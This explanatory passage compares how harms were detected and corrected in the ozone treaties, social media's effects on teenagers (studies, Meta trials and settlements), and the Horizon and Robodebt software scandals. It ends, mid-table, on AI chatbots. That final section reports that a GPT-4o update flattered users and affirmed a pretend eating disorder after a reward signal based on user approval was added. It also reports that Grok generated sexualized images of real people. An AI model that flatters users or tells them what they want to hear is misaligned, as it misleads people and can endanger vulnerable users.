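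The climate treaties also lack some of the ozone treaty's strongest features. Kyoto had no trade penalties for countries that stayed out. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and revises it every five years, and a majority cannot impose a stricter one. Copying Montreal's rules might not have helped much, because countries that expected large costs could have refused to join. Solar power has become about 90% cheaper since 2010, which lowers those costs more than a new voting rule would.

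Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a useful test because they pose a climate problem that resembles the ozone problem. They replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Relatively few companies make them, and substitutes exist for many uses. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which WMO expects to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

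## Social media: twenty years of use and a dispute over the harm

Facebook began at Harvard University in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. By 2024, 90% of American teenagers used YouTube and about 60% used TikTok and Instagram, according to the Pew Research Center. Young people's mental health worsened during part of this period. In a federal survey, the share of girls aged 12–17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021.

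Researchers disagree about how much of this increase social media caused. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media explain much of it. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that most of the evidence is correlational and that young people who are already unwell may use the platforms more.

Two official American reviews in 2023 also seemed to disagree. The Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude social media was sufficiently safe for children. A National Academies committee found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Both can be right, because the Surgeon General was looking for proof of safety and the committee was looking for proof of harm.

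### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook spread from college to college for its first two and a half years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual launch in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with a health survey that many colleges were already giving their students. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same months at colleges that didn't have it yet. Anything that affected all students, such as a recession, would appear in both groups and cancel out.

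Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That would move the median student to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. The economists estimated that this was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm seemed to come from unfavorable comparisons with other students and was larger among those likely to make them, such as students living off campus.

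This is some of the best evidence that social media can cause harm, but it concerns college students using a much simpler product. Facebook had no "Like" button then, and for most of the period it had no news feed.

The study also shows how a slow launch can help people learn about a technology's effects. If Facebook had opened everywhere on the same day, researchers would have had no colleges without it for comparison. But nobody had planned to use the launch this way, and the results appeared 18 years after it began, when billions of people were using social media.

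### Experiments on quitting

Researchers can also pay randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts and compare them with users who keep theirs. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. In 2020, a larger team ran one experiment on Facebook and one on Instagram. The team included employees of Meta, which owns both platforms and was then called Facebook. Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for only the first week. The team published the effects on users' emotions in 2025.

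| Experiment | Participants | Time off the platform | Average improvement in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | about 1,700 | 4 weeks | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks | 0.041 standard deviations |

The improvements are real but small. In 2020, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, although the researchers treated these breakdowns as exploratory. None of the participants was under 18, so the experiments do not directly test the claim about teenagers. They also cannot show the effects of ten years of use starting at age eleven.

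Smaller experiments have given mixed results. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not statistically distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, when people who quit may feel worse because they miss the platform. They added that longer experiments tended to find a benefit. Ferguson's average is close to the result of the 2018 experiment, so the two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it exists and whether it matters.

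### Surveys of teenagers

Evidence about teenagers comes mostly from surveys that ask how much they use social media and how they feel. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three such surveys, covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyze data like these in thousands of reasonable ways, depending on which questions they combine and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the possible analyses and reported the typical result. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong a negative association with well-being.

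Haidt, the psychologist Jean Twenge and others answered that this average hid the group most at risk, because it mixed boys with girls and social media with television and computer games. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of up to about 0.2. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4%, ten times the earlier figure. This is still modest, and no correlation can show whether social media made the girls unhappy or unhappy girls turned to social media.

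### Why a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations might mean that everyone becomes slightly less happy, or that 6% of users become worse off by a full standard deviation, a large drop, while nobody else changes. An experiment cannot easily separate these cases, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the platform at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that people react differently to social media. In 2020 Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The sample is tiny, but a similar mixture in a larger population would produce an average effect near zero even if the 10% suffered badly.

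As with lead's effect on IQ, a small change in the average can put many more people at the extreme. Suppose that distress is normally distributed and that the worst-off 10% of a population are distressed enough to need treatment. If everyone's distress rises by 0.085 standard deviations, the share who need treatment grows to about 11.6%. In a population of 10 million, that is almost 160,000 more people.

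Survey questions about mood barely detect some of the most serious harms. A teenager blackmailed by a stranger with a sexual photograph may suffer terribly, but such cases are too rare to change the average much in a sample of a few thousand.

Experiments on individuals also miss the effects people have on one another. A student who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks, and the average was $59. But the students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students therefore used platforms they would have preferred not to exist, so the number of users is weak evidence of whether a platform does people good.

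### What the companies found

Platforms can study their users much more closely than outsiders can. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the American authorities. The documents included a survey in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

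These figures record what teenagers believed caused their feelings, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The company also pointed out that some of the research involved only about 40 people, and that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Meta and the research company Nielsen ran an earlier experiment in 2020, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. People asked to stop using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. One employee compared this to tobacco companies knowing cigarettes were harmful and keeping quiet. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was harmful may have reported feeling better for that reason. The objection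 is fair, but it applies equally to the published experiments, which reached a similar result.

Some direct harms are much easier to attribute to social media because they happen on the platforms themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, disclosed a 2021 company survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13–15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform within the past week. At a trial in August 2026, witnesses testified that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta admitted publicly, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The states' lawyers also asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about his own team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety (Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*).

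### Closed data

Someone with a machine for measuring lead could test the air near any road. To measure what a teenager sees on Instagram, a researcher needs the company's records or the user's help, and companies have often refused to share the records or restricted the tools for collecting them:

- In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had donated.
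- In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to the interface that thousands of academic studies had relied on, and charged large users $42,000 a month or more.
- In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how public posts spread. Its replacement is open to fewer people.

The companies argued that they had to protect users' privacy. They had some reason to worry, because the public had learned in 2018 that an academic had passed millions of Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But researchers can work with sensitive records under supervision, as medical researchers do, and privacy does not explain why a company would withhold averages across its users.

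Cooperation with a platform has limits too. Michael Wagner, the independent observer chosen by the researchers on the 2020 election project, praised their work but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta knew what data existed, but outsiders could ask only about data they knew of. The project's results on users' emotions took more than four years to appear.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms. The right to public data took effect first. Vetted researchers could not apply for internal data until October 29, 2025, because the European Commission had to write detailed rules. By then Facebook was more than 21 years old. Companies have been slow to comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. The United States has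 no equivalent law, so American researchers still depend largely on volunteers, lawsuits and the companies' goodwill.

### Advertising and attention

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are mostly free, and their owners earn money by showing advertisements. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see. A feature that gets a teenager to put the phone down at midnight reduces the company's revenue, even if the teenager is better off. Béjar testified in August 2026 that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety and measured its products by how often and how long people used them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A specialist interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) also described capturing attention as core to the business.

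Instagram's "Take a Break" feature shows how weak a voluntary measure can be. It reminds users to pause after they have scrolled for a while, and at first very few teenagers turned it on. In 2024 Meta turned it on by default for teenagers, but PBS notes that they can swipe the reminder away.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that limits its own app may lose users to a rival, and the harm may continue there. Meta made this argument when it called for rules that also bind its competitors.

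### Section 230 and the theory of defective design

For most of this period, people who believed a platform had harmed them could rarely get a case to trial in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York court ruling that an online service could be liable for users' posts because it had tried to remove offensive ones, a rule that would have punished services for moderating. From 1997, courts interpreted Section 230 broadly and dismissed most claims connected with users' posts early. Companies therefore seldom had to hand over internal documents or pay for harm, so the law weakened the detection of harm and the motive to correct it, as well as the authority to require correction.

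Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles per hour. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the parents argued that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap had created the filter itself.

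Lawyers then applied this reasoning to infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, notifications and recommendation algorithms. By 2026, young people, families and others had more than 3,000 cases pending together in a California state court and more than 3,000 in a federal one. The judges chose a few representative "bellwether" cases to try first, so that both sides could estimate what the rest were worth.

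### The verdicts of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its platforms. As part of the state's investigation, investigators had posed as children on accounts they set up, so the state did not have to rely entirely on Meta's data.

The next day, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the California addiction cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., argued that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before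 the trial.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app.

Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The case mattered because thousands of others were pending. At $6 million each, 6,000 cases would cost the companies $36 billion.

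The verdict does not settle the scientific dispute, because jurors decided whether the companies' negligence probably contributed to one woman's injuries, while researchers study the platforms' effects on millions of people. A platform could seriously harm one person even if its average effect is close to zero, so a scientist could accept both the verdict and the surveys.

### The objection about speech

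Campaigners celebrated the verdicts, but some defenders of online speech were alarmed. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, a critic of Meta, argues that a lawsuit about design is really a lawsuit about speech because the content causes the harm. Nobody would become addicted, he says, to an Instagram that had all its usual features but showed only videos of paint drying. Every website decides how to display what its users write, and he argues that Section 230 would protect almost nothing if each such decision could lead to a trial.

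The paint example shows that design needs content to have an effect, but it doesn't show that design makes no difference. In another experiment from the 2020 election project, researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, although their accounts and friends had not changed. A platform therefore can't defend its design just by pointing out that nobody would use it without content.

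But the ranking of posts may be protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared platforms that select and arrange posts to newspaper editors. It left open whether that comparison covers algorithms that respond only to users' behavior. A court could therefore protect a platform's ranking and still let people sue over notifications that wake a child at night. The reach of the design theory will depend on where appellate judges draw this line.

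Masnick's concern about small services is harder to answer. Section 230 lets a hobbyist who runs a forum end most lawsuits quickly, while a trial could bankrupt the hobbyist even if the forum won. Meta can afford lawyers and age checks that a small competitor cannot, so the verdicts could strengthen the largest companies. A law that applied only to platforms above a certain size, as the strictest parts of the EU's act do, would reduce this problem, but jury verdicts cannot set such a threshold.

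### The settlements that followed

The companies have since avoided juries. In May they settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next such trial is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026). On August 18 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, and eight days later the company settled with almost all the states. It will pay $12 billion, and roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Spread over ten years, each year's share of the maximum $17.1 billion is about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A legal scholar writing in Fortune (2026) likens it to a 1% tax.

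The required changes may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these, among others, for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to select posts

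If Meta's competitors join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta therefore has a reason to want its competitors regulated, as American CFC producers did before the Montreal Protocol.

Meta's settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, and personalized recommendations stay on unless a teenager turns them off. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and data, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and that the states must apparently keep the auditor's reports confidential. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the claims of individuals and school districts continue.

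New Mexico continued its separate case. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. The judge also ordered safeguards under court supervision, according to Education Week (2026).

In the fall, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to go before a Los Angeles jury. In an interview for *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that settling test cases defeats their purpose, because nobody learns what juries would have decided. The terms are secret, and internal documents that a trial would have made public may stay hidden. The families receive money sooner, but outsiders lose one of their few ways to learn what the companies know.

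### Australia's age limit

Australia chose legislation over lawsuits. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about $35 million), but the law does not punish children or parents. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

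Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first measurements, which Australia's online safety regulator published in July 2026.

| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using social media fell by a twentieth. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or made new ones. The regulator blames weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

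Researchers led by the University of Newcastle found even less change. They surveyed 408 adolescents before the rule began and three months afterwards, when more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About 15–19% reported using a fake account. Daily use declined slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). If use normally rises with age, the law may have reduced the younger group's use by slightly more than the measured decline, but the sample is too small to be sure.

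Children do not seem to have switched to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in chatbot use, although nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest. The government compares the ban to minimum drinking ages, which also reduce a habit without ending it (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). Three months is a short trial, and enforcement has barely begun. The early figures measure use, not mental health, so they cannot yet show whether the law reduces harm.

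### Which steps people have taken

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detection | Partial: researchers have measured average effects on adults, but companies hold most of the data on teenagers |
| Attribution | Fairly clear for direct harms such as unwanted sexual advances; disputed for depression and anxiety |
| Motive | Stronger since the verdicts, although revenue still depends on attention |
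| Authority | Available through design lawsuits in the United States, subject to appeal, and through legislation in the EU and Australia |
| Removal | Under way at Meta and weakly enforced in Australia, with no measured fall in harm |

The correction lag is already five years, counting from the 2021 reports on Haugen's documents, and it is still growing. In that time, the motive and authority to act have grown faster than the evidence attributing harm to social media, as happened with ozone before the 1987 treaty.

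Meta's new limits could also help with attribution. The settlement took effect on August 27, and some of its requirements are due in late December, according to PPC Land. Because the limits end at 18, researchers could compare users just below that age with users just above it, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges with and without Facebook. They would need Meta's data to do this well, but the settlement gives that data to an auditor whose reports the public will probably not see.

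## Faulty official software: the Post Office Horizon and Robodebt cases

The victims of faulty official software usually knew at once that something was wrong, because a public body was demanding money they did not owe. This made the harm easier to recognize than social media's harm to teenagers, the extent of which researchers still dispute. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office blamed thousands of people for losses that existed only in Horizon, its accounting system, and courts convicted about 1,000 of them. In Australia, under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, the government billed more than 400,000 people for benefit overpayments that officials had calculated unlawfully.

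The Horizon case counts against the idea that keeping people in charge of a computer's output gives them time to catch its mistakes. Auditors, investigators, lawyers, judges and jurors all handled Horizon's figures before anyone went to prison, and they worked at ordinary human speed. Australia corrected Robodebt after about four years, while Horizon's victims waited about twenty for a court to rule that they had been right.

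### How Horizon created missing money

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. From 1999 they recorded their sales, payments and cash deliveries on Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. At the end of each accounting period, the cash in the branch had to match Horizon's figure. If there was less cash, the difference was called a "shortfall".

A software error could make Horizon record more money than a branch actually had. In October 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen froze, and each time the subpostmaster pressed "enter" again, Horizon recorded another transfer. It showed £32,000 when there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found about 100 similar incidents going back to 2010.

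The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found, in the first volume of its report, that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Senior Post Office staff also knew, or should have known. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they got the system, but for years the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems.

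The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated almost every shortfall as such a loss. Subpostmasters could not start the next accounting period without signing off the accounts. Some covered the shortfall from their savings. Others signed figures they knew were wrong, which is the crime of false accounting.

### Victim, investigator and prosecutor

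In England and Wales, organizations can bring private prosecutions. From 2000 until the fall of 2013, the Post Office used its own investigators and prosecuted people for stealing from it, so the supposed victim also decided whether the evidence was good enough to prosecute.

Many defendants faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft conviction, which would probably have meant immediate imprisonment. A guilty plea ended the case before anyone had tested Horizon's figures.

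An independent prosecutor would not have been enough to prevent this, because a prosecutor who gets all the evidence from the system's operator is hardly better placed than the operator to notice that it is wrong. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought the cases, relied on the same data and continued for some years after 2013. Britain's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and it had still not finished reviewing those cases in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

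Another 50 to 60 people were accused but not convicted. Thousands of others lost their contracts or repaid money that had never been missing, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of each death, but he considers the connection a real possibility.

### The presumption that computers work

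English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change.

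A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the records of Horizon's errors belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, so a subpostmaster needed evidence from her accusers before they had to prove that Horizon worked. She could usually offer only her own word that she had not taken the money.

There is reason to doubt that the 1984 rule would have changed the outcome of the prosecutions, though the legal commentator David Allen Green suggests it might have (Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*). The rule was in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters over figures from Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon and that also produced false shortfalls. Putting the burden of proof on the prosecution helps only if courts expect a real test of the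 software, and they had come to accept very weak proof that a computer worked. In one case, Britain's highest court was satisfied by a store detective's evidence about a shop's tills.

Requiring proof for every text message or photograph could slow the courts badly, because so many trials now involve computer records. The government therefore suggested in January 2025 that any reform should cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, but she withdrew it after ministers offered to change court rules instead. In the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, cited a minister's letter describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, where criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*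 (2026)).

The new rules may be modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. Such rules would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron, another peer in the March debate, asked how an accused person could challenge a system without access to it, and changing the presumption alone would not provide that access.

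### How the subpostmasters won

In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. Later that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing Horizon's figures, helped found the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Subpostmasters who had each believed they were alone could now compare their experiences.

Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. A year later, Second Sight reported that the Post Office had acknowledged two defects in Horizon affecting 76 branches. That month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it at several trials had failed to disclose errors he knew about. The prosecutions soon stopped, but the Post Office did not share this advice with the people already convicted. It ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

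By then the Post Office had strong reasons not to examine Horizon too closely. Admitting that the system was unreliable would have cast doubt on every past conviction and exposed the Post Office to claims from thousands of people. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned with Arbuthnot, estimates that it spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position (Parallel Parliament).

About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error records, which let the judge, Peter Fraser, see the same kinds of fault at different branches. A jury considering one branch's missing money had never been able to see that pattern. In December 2019 Fraser called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat" and ruled that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

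Pooling their complaints gave the claimants evidence that none could have obtained alone, but it was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million. Most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case, leaving the claimants about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each.

The judgment did not clear anyone's criminal record, because each conviction needed its own appeal. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but by the start of 2024 the total was still below 100. That January, the broadcaster ITV showed a drama about Bates and the others, and within days the government promised a law to exonerate the victims. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act received royal assent in May and quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own act. Legislatures very rarely overturn court verdicts, and these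 laws may have cleared a few people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk because reviewing every case separately would have taken years longer.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Officials compared people's reported earnings with tax office records, which often gave only a total for the year. Until 2015, a discrepancy was a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, if the person did not supply the missing details, officials or their software divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

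Suppose someone works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$520 a fortnight. To keep the numbers simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned A$2,000, received no benefit | Earned A$1,000 |
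| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, correctly received A$520 | Earned A$1,000, entitled to only A$70 |
| Overpayment | None | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

She reported everything honestly, and the tax office's total is correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year, a poor assumption about people who claim benefits, many of whom have irregular work. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which would raise her bill to A$6,435.

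To clear herself, a welfare recipient accused of owing a debt under Robodebt had to find payslips that could be several years old. Legally the government had to prove that she owed the money, but in practice Robodebt made her prove that she didn't. The legal presumption that computers work correctly put the same burden on British subpostmasters.

In the scheme's first year, staff did much of this work by hand but still used averaging. Automation from 2016 greatly increased the number of errors. The department soon went from looking into about 20,000 discrepancies a year to sending up to 20,000 notices a week.

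### The advice officials left alone

In December 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer in Australia's Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal ministers approved the next year nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. Officials expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, so admitting the problem would have created a budget shortfall.

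By January 2017 newspapers were carrying many complaints, and volunteers were collecting people's stories on the website #NotMyDebt. Staff also objected. From March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn of his rulings. An outside law firm also advised against averaging in 2018, but the department left the advice in draft.

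Two test cases finally forced a decision. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service. The department withdrew her debt, which threatened to end her case before a judge could rule on the method. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In September, the government's chief legal adviser concluded that the debts had no proper basis, and in November officials stopped relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

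By the time a judge approved the first settlement in 2021, it was clear that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It refunded the money, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also revealed how much officials had known.

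Those revelations led the victims' lawyers to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The new sum averages A$3,800 per person and is more than four times the total earlier compensation. The government plans to exempt the payments from tax (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). SBS News puts the scheme's full cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, twice the savings officials had originally hoped for.

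### Four years and twenty

The figures of four years for Robodebt and twenty for Horizon are counted from each system's first use. The lag from the first credible public warning to correction was about three years for Robodebt and ten for Horizon, or fifteen if correction means overturning the convictions.

Robodebt's error was easier to prove than Horizon's. Anyone with payslips could see the effect of averaging, and because officials had used the same method on everyone, one legal concession undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. Horizon's errors were intermittent and differed from branch to branch, and only the supplier could trace most of them. Its victims also had criminal records, which made people less likely to believe them. Amato had the support of a public legal service, while the subpostmasters had to find investors willing to fund their case.

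The speed of each harm also affected how easily people noticed it. Robodebt sent out so many demands in a few months that recipients and reporters quickly recognized a pattern. Courts convicted only one or two subpostmasters a week, across a network of more than 11,000 branches, so each case looked like one dishonest person. Thalidomide's harm would have been similarly easy to overlook if the drug had caused only a few extra birth defects of a common kind. But Robodebt also hurt about forty times as many people as have sought compensation over Horizon.

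In both countries people detected the harm early, but the body that could fix the system also judged the complaints about it. Some shortfalls and overpayments were real, so neither body could believe everyone who complained. Each could have counted how many people were reporting the same problem, or let an outsider do so, which is the idea behind proposals for reporting AI incidents. Instead, officials treated each complaint as a question about that person's honesty or record-keeping.

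The Post Office continued to judge claims against itself even after it had lost. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that it runs the largest of the compensation schemes and that the inquiry criticized its "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to many claims. The Post Office's response to the inquiry, *We apologise unreservedly*, puts the total paid under all the schemes at more than £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people. Williams has recommended a permanent public body to compensate people wronged by other public bodies.

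He has not yet published his findings on who was responsible. In July he wrote that the other five volumes were some months from completion, partly because he must first let the people he criticizes respond (Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Branches still use a version of Horizon, and evidence from subpostmasters and Fujitsu has made him less sure that it is as reliable as he had assumed. In March, the first appeal over a Capture conviction was on its way to court. The defendant had died, and the Post Office was opposing it.

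## AI chatbots and image generators: harms fixed in days and harms still open

The Post Office defended Horizon for about twenty years, but companies have responded to some chatbot harms within days or weeks. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, after users complained that it had begun to flatter them absurdly. X, a social media platform, took about two weeks to restrict its chatbot, Grok, after users posted large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people, and the restrictions did not block all such images. Other harms remain unresolved. People have warned since 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions or contribute to suicides, and the number of lawsuits alleging such harms is still growing.

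### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes part of ChatGPT's reply: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

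Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to how the company trained the update. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

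The update had passed several checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill and behavior | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Did not block the release |
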